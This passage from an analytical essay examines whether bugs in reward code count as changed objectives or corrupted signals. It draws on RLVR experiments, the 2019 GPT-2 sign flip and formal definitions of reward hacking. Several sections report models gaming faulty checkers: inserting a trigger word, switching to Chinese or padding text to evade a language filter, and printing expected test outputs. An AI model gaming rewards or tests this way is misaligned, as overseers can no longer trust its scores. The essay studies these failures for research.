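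The newest results, from September 2026, show that the effect of random rewards depends heavily on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after some more specialised data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When trained on answers from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. When trained on answers from the earlier version, they gained 0.6 and 4.5 points respectively. The test problems were synthetic, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of these gains, and chance differences in the rewards can't explain the gap between the versions because both received the same ones.

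The instructions also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. They conclude that training can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use reliably, even if the reward carries no information about which answers are right. The averages are more informative than the best runs, which exaggerate the effect because identifying them requires the correct answers.

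Some of the original gain may also reflect a weak baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which require no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. If changing the prompt can help nearly as much as training on random rewards, the training probably taught the model little new mathematics.

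Wrong answer keys also affect models differently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, apparently because they had fitted the wrong answers.

The causes remain disputed, but the implemented reward does not by itself determine what a model learns. It is therefore risky to infer a bug from a trained model's behaviour, or to take good results as proof that there is none. A team training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifier that returned random numbers might have seen a 21-point gain and concluded that its code worked.

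### Noise or a different objective

When a verifier's errors are random and J is above zero, a policy's average reported score is FPR + J × its accuracy. The faulty verifier therefore ranks all policies in the same order as a perfect one, and collecting more answers averages the errors out. This holds less well with a KL penalty, because the errors weaken the reward relative to the penalty, which favours policies closer to the original model and changes which policy is best. When J is below zero, the order reverses, so more data makes the model worse, as it did after the 2019 sign flip.

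Averaging cannot remove an error that a model can trigger. The checker with the "python" fault rewards an answer if it is right *or* contains that word. This objective is clear but bad, and a model that always writes "python" satisfies it perfectly. Treating the fault as a change of objective therefore makes sense, even if the programmer only made a mistake in a text search.

A model that always adds correctly still earns the maximum reward from the "python" checker, so the fault adds an easier way to succeed without removing the intended one. A sign flip would instead give that model the minimum reward.

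Systematic false negatives are harder to classify. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so J was close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, so the faulty checker delayed their learning but did not prevent it.

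The models learned what triggered the checker's error and changed their behaviour to avoid it, so the error was not just noise. In effect, the checker rewarded only answers that were both right and not in English. This objective was a stricter version of the original, since every rewarded answer was still right. Whether it did any harm depends on what else the designers wanted. If they only need correct sums, they have lost some training time, but if they also want to read the working in English, the model has learned the wrong thing even though its accuracy score looks fine.

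A model can't always avoid a false negative. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there whatever it does. Such a fault acts more like missing feedback than a new objective. Ordinary parser faults seem to be only partly avoidable. A model can learn to put its answer in a box or to leave out `\[`, but it can do little about a reference answer that contains words the checker can't parse. This may be why real false negatives can do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in the TinyV experiments by Xu and colleagues, training with a rule-based checker ended at 51.82 percent, compared with 54.46 percent when a small language model recovered some of the wrongly rejected answers.

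Classifying a bug by its effect on training is awkward because the effect depends on the model. The "python" fault ruined one Qwen model and had almost no effect on another that never used the word. The same line of code would then be a changed objective for the first model and harmless for the second, and a developer could not classify the bug without knowing what the model was likely to write.

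## Whether formal definitions count a bug as a changed objective or a corrupted signal

Most formal accounts of faulty rewards compare the reward function that the designers intended with the one that the learning algorithm receives. Bugs and badly chosen objectives both make the two differ. Researchers disagree about whether to treat the received reward as a damaged copy of the intended one or as the system's objective, whatever its origin.

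### The channel view

The most general version of the channel view comes from the 2017 paper in which Everitt and colleagues introduced the robot in the shower. In the abstract, they list software bugs and sensory errors as reasons an agent may observe higher or lower rewards than it should. The robot may get its maximum reward because of a short circuit or a buffer overflow, a programming error in which data spill into a neighbouring area of memory.

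Their model is the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, or CRMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A CRMDP adds a *corruption function* C, which takes the current state s and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent sees:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

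Where the reward is not corrupted, C returns the true reward. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Bugs are easy to express as C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a full sign flip is C_s(r) = 1 − r in every state. If a parser rejects "0.5" when the key is 1/2, C changes that answer's reward from 1 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

The boat race also fits. The true reward might be the boat's final position or its finishing time, and C raises the observed reward on the loop in the lagoon. Everitt and colleagues label this example "reward misspecification" but still count it as corruption, because they wanted to unify such errors. The word "corruption" therefore no longer indicates where the error occurred. According to a footnote, they could equally have defined the model by a true and an observed reward function, with C as any difference between them. Every bug in reward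 code and every badly chosen objective would then count as corrupt reward.

Their positive results need a stronger assumption. The designers must have made sure that the reward is correct in some states, such as when the agent is in the lab, and that at most a fixed number of other states are corrupt. A parser that misjudges only a few forms of answer might satisfy this assumption, but a sign flip would not, because it changes every reward except 0.5, including those in the lab.

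A CRMDP doesn't directly describe random errors, because C always gives the same output for the same state and true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower model that does. It treats the verifier as a "stochastic reward channel" that turns a right answer's 1 into a 0 with one probability and a wrong answer's 0 into a 1 with another. These probabilities are the false-negative and false-positive rates (FNR and FPR) from the previous section.

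Because this model describes how the signal was damaged, it also suggests how to undo the damage on average. One of the paper's two corrections replaces the observed reward with an unbiased estimate of the true one. The earlier formula for the average reported score shows how this can work:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

Here J is again 1 − FPR − FNR. If both error rates are 0.1, J is 0.8, so an accepted answer gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. The verifier accepts a right answer nine times out of ten, so right answers average 1, and wrong ones average 0. For a full sign flip, both error rates are 1 and the formula gives 1 minus the observed reward, which restores the original reward. If J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero.

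The other correction needs only the false-negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by having a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Both corrections beat uncorrected training in their mathematics experiments. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also treats corruption as random flips and estimates their probabilities before correcting for them. These corrections are the best practical argument for the channel view, because someone who regarded the verifier's output as the objective would have no reason to correct it.

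However, one of the errors that Cai and colleagues want to model is not random. When the key is 1/3, the checker rejects 12/36 every time. The false-negative rate therefore depends on how often the model leaves fractions unreduced, and it falls if the model learns to reduce them, even though the code hasn't changed. A pair of error rates thus describes a checker and a model together, at one point in training. Rechecking answers during training can track changes in the false-negative rate but not the false-positive rate, because it covers only rejected answers.

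### The objective view

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues place an *implemented reward function* between the agent and the intended reward. They describe it as an object with "well-defined input-output behavior" that turns information about the state into a number, typically a program on a nearby computer. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid:

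reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area

Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of the minus. The program then gives a point for each rock, so it rewards an agent for filling the goal area with rocks. In the paper's notation, the intended and implemented rewards are the same general function with different parameters. The typo produces another parameter value, and the notation doesn't distinguish it from one chosen deliberately.

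The argument for the objective view is that the only reward the learning algorithm receives is the program's output, so the program determines which policy is best and which updates occur, whatever caused the fault. Leike and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. Gupta and Joshi use both views. They model verifier errors as noise on an intended reward, but also write that training optimises for what the verifier rewards "rather than what its designer intended".

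Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, and tampering. By their account, gaming becomes possible when the function gives high reward to undesired behaviour, which a mistyped sign can cause as easily as a bad choice. Most bugs in reward code therefore count as gaming, since they existed before training and the agent did not interfere with anything. A better reward model is the usual remedy for gaming, but it would have made the output worse in the case of the 2019 sign flip.

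The incident also closely fits another of their categories, the *reward-result gap*, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that a perfect observer would infer from the trained agent's behaviour. An observer of the faulty GPT-2 would have inferred a preference for text that the reward model scored low, so the gap was very large. But most of the causes they list, such as sparse rewards, too little exploration and stalled training, are reasons why an agent fails to learn what earns reward, whereas GPT-2 learned this very well.

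Like the channel view, the objective view is too broad. If the objective is the whole function from behaviour to score, then standing in the shower earns 1 under that function, and the short circuit becomes part of the robot's objective. Almost nothing would then count as a channel failure. To avoid this, a supporter of the objective view has to decide where the reward function ends.

The tampering paper offers one boundary by treating influence on the reward program and influence on the program's inputs as separate problems. Applied to bugs, this would make a faulty comparison of 0.5 with 1/2 part of the objective, and the model reasoning that reached Anthropic's graders a faulty input. The boundary doesn't settle how to classify the sign flip, because the reward function could consist only of OpenAI's reward model or also include the arithmetic that follows it.

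### Specification gaming in recent documents

Definitions of specification gaming and reward hacking rarely mention coding errors, but most are broad enough to include them. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines specification gaming as occurring when the designer-provided specification is "flawed in a way that the designers did not ...". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise contrasts a flawed specification with goal misgeneralisation.

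A bug is a flaw that the designers did not foresee, but "specification" is as ambiguous here as "blueprint" was in DeepMind's other scheme. If it means the design document rather than the code, OpenAI's specification was sound, and the only other category is goal misgeneralisation. That requires good performance in training and bad performance in new situations, but the faulty GPT-2 was already writing explicit text during training. On this reading, the sign flip fits neither category.

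*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by defining goal misspecification as a failure of "the objective used to train an AI" to capture what people intend. OpenAI's program used the reversed objective in training, so the bug counts as goal misspecification. Clear definitions have not produced an agreed scheme, however. The same paper says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas Everitt and colleagues place their work on tampering entirely within outer alignment, which concerns what training rewards.

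Anthropic's list of causes of reward hacks includes an incorrect reward signal, which would cover coding errors. According to *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, an online review of the company's model cards, Anthropic describes reward hacking as finding a loophole that meets the rules of a task but violates its intent. This description fits a model that prints the outputs a test expects instead of solving the problem. It doesn't fit the sign flip well, because the program directly rewarded what the labellers' rules prohibited, so GPT-2 did not need a loophole.

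*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online post, argues that the term has two meanings. One is exploiting a misspecified training reward, where the model scores highly through a strategy its developers would have preferred not to reward. The other is *task gaming*, where the model cheats on a task given in its instructions. The sign flip is an example of exploitation without task gaming, since GPT-2 was only continuing excerpts from books. A model can also learn to cheat on tasks even if its training reward was correct, so cheating alone is not evidence of a bug in the reward code.

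### Why the training data cannot decide

The 2017 paper shows why an agent would need outside information to work out that its reward is corrupt. Suppose there are three states, in which the agent observes rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| State | Observed reward | True reward if the signal is sound | True reward if the signal is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

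The agent sees the same numbers in both cases, however often it visits these states. Suppose it has ten steps and can stay in any state. Staying in C earns 10 points of true reward if the signal is sound and 0 if it is reversed. Staying in A earns 0 if the signal is sound and 10 if it is reversed, and staying in B earns 5 either way. Whatever the agent does, its totals for the two cases add up to 10, because the two possible true rewards in each state add up to 1.

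Everitt and colleagues use this reversal to prove a *no free lunch* theorem. They measure *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for the actual situation. In the example, the best policy earns 10 in either case. Always staying in C risks a regret of 10, while staying in B guarantees a regret of 5. No policy can guarantee a regret below 5, because if its total rewards in the two cases add up to 10, one of them must be 5 or lower.

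The general proof starts with any true reward R and corruption function C. It pairs them with the reversed reward, 1 − R, and a second corruption function that undoes the reversal and then applies C. Both pairs produce the same observations. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. The sign flip at OpenAI was, in effect, a real case of this reversal.

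The researchers do not find the theorem surprising, since allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Engineers normally assume that their reward code is mostly right. But the more recent *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the problem remains under a much stronger assumption, that the verifier accepts every correct response and so its only errors are false positives. This assumption excludes a sign flip.

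The paper then considers a monitor that can see the complete training record, including the prompts, responses, verdicts, model parameters and gradients. Correctness affects this record only through the verdicts, so the record looks the same whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong. The monitor will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. Even knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to identify them. For any accepted answer, some assignment of right and wrong fits the record and makes the monitor's judgement of that answer wrong at least half the time.

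Anyone who reads the record could notice that 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong, but only by using knowledge of arithmetic that the verdicts do not supply. Moya and colleagues call a check of an answer's true correctness an *audit*, and each audit rules out every assignment that disagrees with it. One outside fact would also settle the three-state example. If the designers know that state A is worth 0, they can conclude that the signal is not reversed.

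An audit can show that a reward is wrong, but not whether the objective changed or the signal was corrupted. Suppose an audit establishes that the true rewards in the example are 1, 0.5 and 0. The designer may have written down the wrong ranking, or a programmer may have reversed the right one. The true reward, the observed reward and the corruption function are identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires other facts, such as what the design document says, how the code changed and what the programmer meant to do. For the 2019 incident, the labellers' instructions and OpenAI's account supply these facts.

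### Rewards that rank policies differently

Definitions of reward hacking avoid this problem by ignoring the cause. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a definition that compares how two reward functions rank policies. Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under each function. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

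V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

Each reward function ranks a different policy higher. Skalse and colleagues call the corrupted and uncorrupted rewards of a CRMDP "exactly analogous" to their own proxy and true rewards. They also consider the line between gaming and tampering somewhat imprecise, because if the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise all of it.

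Flipping the sign of the entire reward makes it as hackable as a reward can be, because the flip reverses the ranking of every pair of policies that differ in true reward.

A parser fault usually makes the reward hackable too. For example, the checker that accepts "1/2" but not "0.5" gives no reward to a model that always writes "0.5", even though that model is always right. A model that writes "1/2" half the time and a wrong answer otherwise earns 0.5 on average. The less accurate model gets more reward, so the reward is hackable even though the checker never accepts a wrong answer. "Hackable" is an odd word for this, because the second model has not exploited anything.

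Whether a bug makes a reward hackable can depend on which policies are possible. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Suppose a bug drops the kitchen from the reward. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the faulty reward never scores a worse choice above a better one, so it is unhackable. If the robot can also act at random, it might clean just the attic, half the time. The faulty reward is then hackable, because it scores this above always cleaning just the kitchen, which achieves twice as much.

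Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all random policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models normally sample their words at random, so this strict result is the relevant one for them.

Some bugs still pass this test. A program that returns 10 instead of 1 for a right answer ranks policies correctly, and a verifier with purely random errors and a J above zero does so on average. A verifier that tosses a coin also passes, because its average reward is constant. The definition is therefore a strict test of whether a reward is safe to optimise, but it does little to distinguish one bug from another. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative, because it counts any two policies that the rewards rank differently, even if training would never lead from one to the other.

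### Proxies that start out correlated

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking should also require the proxy to be reasonable in the first place. For example, optimising the exact negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but they say this is arguably not reward hacking, because the negative was never a good proxy.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a *base policy*, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

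In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy is reasonable. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, but cars on the ramps stood still, which made their commutes extremely long.

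A full sign flip has a correlation of −1, so this definition excludes it. It also excludes the 2019 incident if the reward model's score, r, stands for the true reward, because the model is identical to the original when training starts, so the KL penalty is zero and the faulty program returns −r.

If a bug had reversed only the penalty, the program would have returned r at the start, which is a perfect correlation. Training would then have pushed the model towards text that the original would hardly ever write. If that text was worse than the original's, this bug would count as reward hacking, and the actual one would not. Two sign errors in the same formula can therefore get opposite verdicts. (Strictly, the definition assumes a fixed reward function, while the penalty changes with the model.)

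For a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the correlation follows from the error rates. If a share c of the base policy's answers is right, and the verifier accepts a share a of all its answers, then

correlation = J × √[c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a))]

The square root is positive, so the correlation has the same sign as J, as long as J is measured on the base policy's own answers. For these verifiers, requiring a positive correlation therefore means requiring J to be above zero at the start. The checker in Gupta and Joshi's example rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.9. If half the answers are right, its correlation with the true reward is also about 0.9.

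Most parser faults pass this test, because a parser that misreads some formats usually still accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. But the result depends on the model as well as the code, as the effects on training do. If the parser can't read any of the base policy's answers, every reward is 0 and the correlation is undefined. PyTorch's default rule scores a wrong answer inside tags above a right answer without them, so the correlation would be negative if a model put tags only around its wrong answers.

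Under this definition, whether reward hacking then occurs depends on the result of training. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the "python" fault left the Qwen model far less accurate than before training, which is reward hacking. With the "Certainly" fault, the model still improved, so this was not reward hacking, although the model learned to use the trigger and did worse than with a correct checker.

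Laidlaw and colleagues also call the proxy itself hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The "Certainly" checker is hackable because a model could open every answer with that word, get every sum wrong and still earn the maximum. The checker that rejected right answers containing `\[` is not hackable by this definition, because it rewards only right answers and a model must therefore get every sum right to earn the maximum. That checker is hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

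The correlation also affects what a remedy can achieve. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the correlation is positive, a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy keeps the trained policy from doing worse than the base policy. Their penalty measures distance differently from the usual KL penalty. Its required strength is proportional to √(1 − correlation²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The theorem does not cover a reversed reward, where any gain in the proxy is an equal loss in true reward and a penalty can only limit the damage. A team can therefore train cautiously with many faulty parsers, but it has to find and correct a reversed sign.

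The definition still doesn't separate a changed objective from a corrupted signal. Besides the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues tested a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot also gets reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Average speed, the proxy in the traffic simulation, is a badly chosen objective, while the sprinkler corrupts what the robot observes, much like the shower. Both count as reward hacking because the proxy correlated with the true reward at first and the trained policy did worse than the base policy.

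The table below applies the definitions to several faults, assuming that a model can act at random. The last column gives the Qwen model's results for the four faulty arithmetic checkers. The last row is a badly chosen objective with no bug, which the definitions classify the same way as the "python" fault.

| Reward | Corrupt in the CRMDP sense | Ranks some policies in the wrong order | Positive correlation at the start | Reward hacking by the correlation definition |
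|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sign flip | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | No, random noise | No, on average | Yes | No |
| Rejects right answers that contain `\[` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed as a proxy for short commutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

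## The case for treating bugs as a separate kind of failure

Definitions that compare an intended reward with an observed one classify a designer's bad choice and a programmer's error the same way. Software engineers have long distinguished the two, and their reasons also apply to reward code, which is a program written for a purpose.

### Verification and validation

Engineers *verify* a program by checking it against its specification, and *validate* it by checking that the specification describes the right thing. Barry Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

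A program can be well written and still fail because its purpose was poorly defined. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes an order-processing project whose programmers did excellent structured work but put too little effort into defining what the whole system should do. The resulting system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the earlier manual one, and better programming would not have helped.

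The boat race program also passes verification and fails validation. It rewarded the game's points, as OpenAI's researchers had decided it should, but points were a poor measure of racing. The 2019 sign flip fails verification, because the formula and the labellers' instructions were sound but the program departed from them. Neither a corrupt reward Markov decision process nor the objective view distinguishes between these two kinds of failure.

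In practice the line between verification and validation is less sharp. National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which covers the Space Shuttle's software, defines the two terms in much the same way but adds that practitioners no longer try to separate the activities. That is sensible, since a team might find both a stray minus sign and a badly chosen proxy in a single review of reward code. But the team's next step still depends on which kind of problem it has found.

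Verification also needs a specification that a program could fail to meet. Boehm repeats a warning from 1961 about requirements such as "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it". The reward specification "reward good answers" is just as vague. A reversed sign would clearly violate it, but nobody could use it to decide whether 2/4 should count as 1/2.

### From fault to failure

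*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) splits what people loosely call a bug into three parts. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state, such as a wrong value in memory, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or suspected cause of an error.

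They define correct service by what the system is for, not by what its specification says. A system can therefore fail because it doesn't comply with the specification or because the specification doesn't adequately describe the intended function. They call the second problem a specification fault. The boat race and the sign flip were both failures, but only the boat race had a specification fault.

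The parts form a chain, because the failure of one component is a fault for the next component that relies on it. The sign flip went through these steps:

1. The refactor left a wrong sign in the code, which is the fault.
2. When the program scored a text, it held a reversed reward in memory, which is an error.
3. It passed that number to the learning algorithm, so the reward program failed.
4. For the learning algorithm, the reversed reward was a fault from outside, and it led to errors in the model's parameters.
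5. The model wrote explicit text, which is the failure that people saw.

Much of the dispute between the channel view and the objective view seems to come from describing different steps. "The bug corrupted the signal" describes step 3, while "the bug changed the objective" describes step 4, where the algorithm optimises whatever number it gets. The word "bug" itself refers to step 1, and all three descriptions can be true of the same incident.

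A fault can also be *dormant*, meaning that it has not yet produced an error. The checker that accepted any answer containing "python" ruined one Qwen model and hardly affected another. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the same fault was active in the first model's training run and dormant in the other's. A developer can therefore name the fault without knowing what the model is likely to write.

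Some errors disappear before they cause a failure. For example, if a bug adds 5 points to every score, GRPO removes the extra points when it subtracts the group's average. The code still has a fault, which could become harmful if the team switched to an algorithm that does not subtract an average.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that come with a warning from those that do not. Training code that scores a crashed check as 0 turns a failure with a warning into one without.

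### When a program malfunctions

Treating bugs as a separate kind of failure assumes that a program can be wrong, and not just do something nobody wanted. Philosophers have asked what justifies this assumption. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Angius, Primiero and Turner, revised 2025), gives the example of a phone app that should block calls from call centres but starts to block the owner's contacts. On a causal theory, an artefact's function is whatever its physical capacities let it do, so the app has just gained a new function. On an intentional theory, its function is what the designer or user meant it to do, so the app is malfunctioning.

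The objective view of reward code resembles the causal theory. If the objective is whatever the running code rewards, the code can never implement it incorrectly, but can only differ from what someone would have liked. The intentional theory allows for mistakes, but leaves unclear whether the function is in the artefact or in somebody's mind.

Raymond Turner, who co-wrote the entry, treats the specification as the standard of correctness. He says something is a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If a model of a system doesn't match the system, people revise the model, but if a system doesn't match its specification, they revise the system. The same document can serve as either. For example, if a team finds that its notes on a reward function disagree with the code, the notes were a description if the team edits them to match, and a specification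 if it edits the code instead.

OpenAI called the sign flip a bug, which treats the formula and the labelling rules as the standard the program should be corrected to meet. Xin's contract matrix depends on the same idea, because it counts a rejection as a defect only where the checker's stated scope is the standard for correcting the checker. Turner concedes that his account is idealised. People do revise specifications, for instance when meeting them would cost too much or when they turn out not to express what the client wanted.

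The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that a machine's actual behaviour cannot show which function it was meant to compute. If he is right, nobody could work out the standard for a program just by watching it run. A machine gives only finitely many answers, and these fit more than one function. It may also break down, and an observer can't dismiss an odd answer as a breakdown without already knowing what the machine was meant to compute. Kripke's best-known example is "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so a record of small sums fits both operations equally well.

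One real example is the checker with a relative tolerance, which starts to accept answers that are off by one when the key reaches 10,000. Its verdicts would be the same whether it implemented a sensible rule incorrectly or a strange rule correctly. The proof that training data cannot reveal a corrupted reward leads to a related conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler example from electronics. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if low means true. A similar case is common in reward code. Many training programs minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, so whether a function that returns −r contains a sign flip depends on the code that calls it, not on anything inside the function. The function is correct if that code minimises the result and wrong if it maximises it.

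### Philosophers who deny that software malfunctions

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, accept that programs have functions but deny they can break in the way a screwdriver can. A single screwdriver can have a bent tip while others of the same type work. Copies of a program are all alike, so if one copy doesn't do its job, none of them do, and the problem is in the design. They add that such software may well work "correctly for the unintended design". OpenAI's refactored program fits this description well, since it worked correctly as a program for training a model to write explicit text.

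By this argument, a bug differs from the failure of the robot in the shower. The robot's sensor short-circuits in one place at one time, so an identical robot in a dry room would get the right reward. Every copy of OpenAI's faulty program, however, would have reversed the score.

Even if the sign flip is a design error, it can be separated from the boat race by dividing design into steps, as Floridi and colleagues do. Their example is a program for factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Someone states the task, defines a function from whole numbers to whole numbers, designs an algorithm, writes it in a programming language and runs it on a machine. An algorithm that added where it should multiply would be wrong even though the stated task was right.

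Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* had already proposed a taxonomy of computing errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists its three sorts of error: inconsistent requirements, programs that violate their specifications, and hardware breakdowns. According to the Encyclopedia, the second sort can occur at several levels, including a specification that omits something its users required. By that account, the boat race and the sign flip are the same sort of error at different levels. In the boat race, the specification didn't match the intention, and in the sign flip, the code didn't match the specification.

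Dewhurst (2020) disputes the vocabulary, arguing in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, and that neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction. This does little to weaken the case for treating bugs as a separate category, because that case requires programming errors to exist but doesn't require them to be malfunctions.

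In *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) examine the claim that every software failure without a hardware cause is a design error. They find that it rests on two presuppositions about software and its makers, including one they call "complete control". Reward code gives some reason to doubt that developers have such control. PyTorch's mathematics reward can score the same correct answer differently on machines with and without Math-Verify, although the reward code is identical and no hardware has failed. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the two installations are different programs, but the developer who wrote the reward code may not control which one a user runs.

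### Asking the author

If people set the standard of correctness, the natural way to identify a bug is to show the code to its author and ask whether they would correct it without changing their mind about what they want.

In this test, "want" has to refer to the rule for giving reward rather than the final aim. The researchers behind the boat race wanted a boat that finished the race, and they still wanted this after they saw it going in circles. If "want" referred to that aim, they too could correct the reward without changing their minds, and every bad objective would count as a bug. Before training, they would have said that the program should reward the game's points. Afterwards, they would have had to choose a different rule, so the boat race is not a bug.

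Avižienis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction among faults that people introduce without malice. They divide these faults into *mistakes*, which are unintended actions the developer is unaware of, and *bad decisions*, where the developer did what they intended but the intention was wrong. Bad decisions often come to light only after the system has behaved unacceptably, which is how OpenAI learned about the lagoon.

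The sign flip passes the test easily. Whoever refactored the code would have restored the sign immediately, and the instructions to the labellers would have stayed the same.

Whether the tolerance fault is a bug depends on what the author intended. The author might not correct it after only reading the code, because a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 looks reasonable. They would also need to see a few scores, such as a reward for answering 10,001 when the key is 10,000. An author who meant "the same number, allowing for rounded decimals" would then fix the code and keep the rule, so the fault is a bug. An author who had decided that 1 in 10,000 was close enough for any number would have to reconsider the rule, so the fault is in the specification. The same line of code is classified differently in each case, as one would expect from Kripke's argument.

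A thin test suite is harder to classify. Most authors, if shown that their sorting tests accept an empty list, would say that the output has to contain the original items and would add a test, so that gap is a bug. But they could keep adding tests this way for a long time, because a finite set of tests will nearly always accept some wrong program. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. An author may recognize each gap as a bug once somebody points it out, but no single correction would fix the thinness of the whole suite.

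Some teams also leave gaps in their reward code on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues note that deliberate faults without malice usually come from trade-offs, for example to save money or keep a system fast. A team might know that its ten tests will let a few bad programs through, but accept this because a hundred tests would slow training down. If the model then learns to exploit the gaps, the team made a bad decision rather than a mistake.

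In the table, the "rule" is what the author would have said the reward should measure.

| Case | Does the code follow the rule? | Does the rule serve the aim? | Would the author correct it without a change of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boat race | Yes | No | No |
| Tolerance, where the rule was "equal apart from rounding" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance, where the rule was "within 1 in 10,000" | Yes | Not for large whole numbers | No |
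| Sorting tests that accept an empty list by oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting tests that the team knowingly kept short | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Typing mistake in the design document, copied faithfully into the code | Yes, as written down | No | Yes |

The last row shows that the author's test and verification can give different results. Avižienis and colleagues count typographical mistakes as specification faults. If a designer writes a plus sign instead of a minus and a programmer copies it, the code matches the document and passes verification, but the designer would still correct both the document and the code without a second thought. The mistake is therefore a bug under the author's test. This seems right, because it is much more like a slip in the code than like the choice to reward points in a boat race.

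The test is weaker when applied after a problem appears, because an author who has just seen an embarrassing result has a reason to say that they never meant it, and may even believe this. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify. Evidence from before the problem appeared is better than a recollection. For example, the comment in cobi-inc's grader that an unreduced fraction should not be marked correct is good evidence that its rejection of 2/4 was deliberate.

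### Rewards with no specification but the code

A more serious objection is that many rewards have no specification apart from the code. Someone writes a reward function in an afternoon, looks at a few scores and starts training. The code then has no specification to violate, so anyone who calls its behaviour a bug is inventing a standard after the fact.

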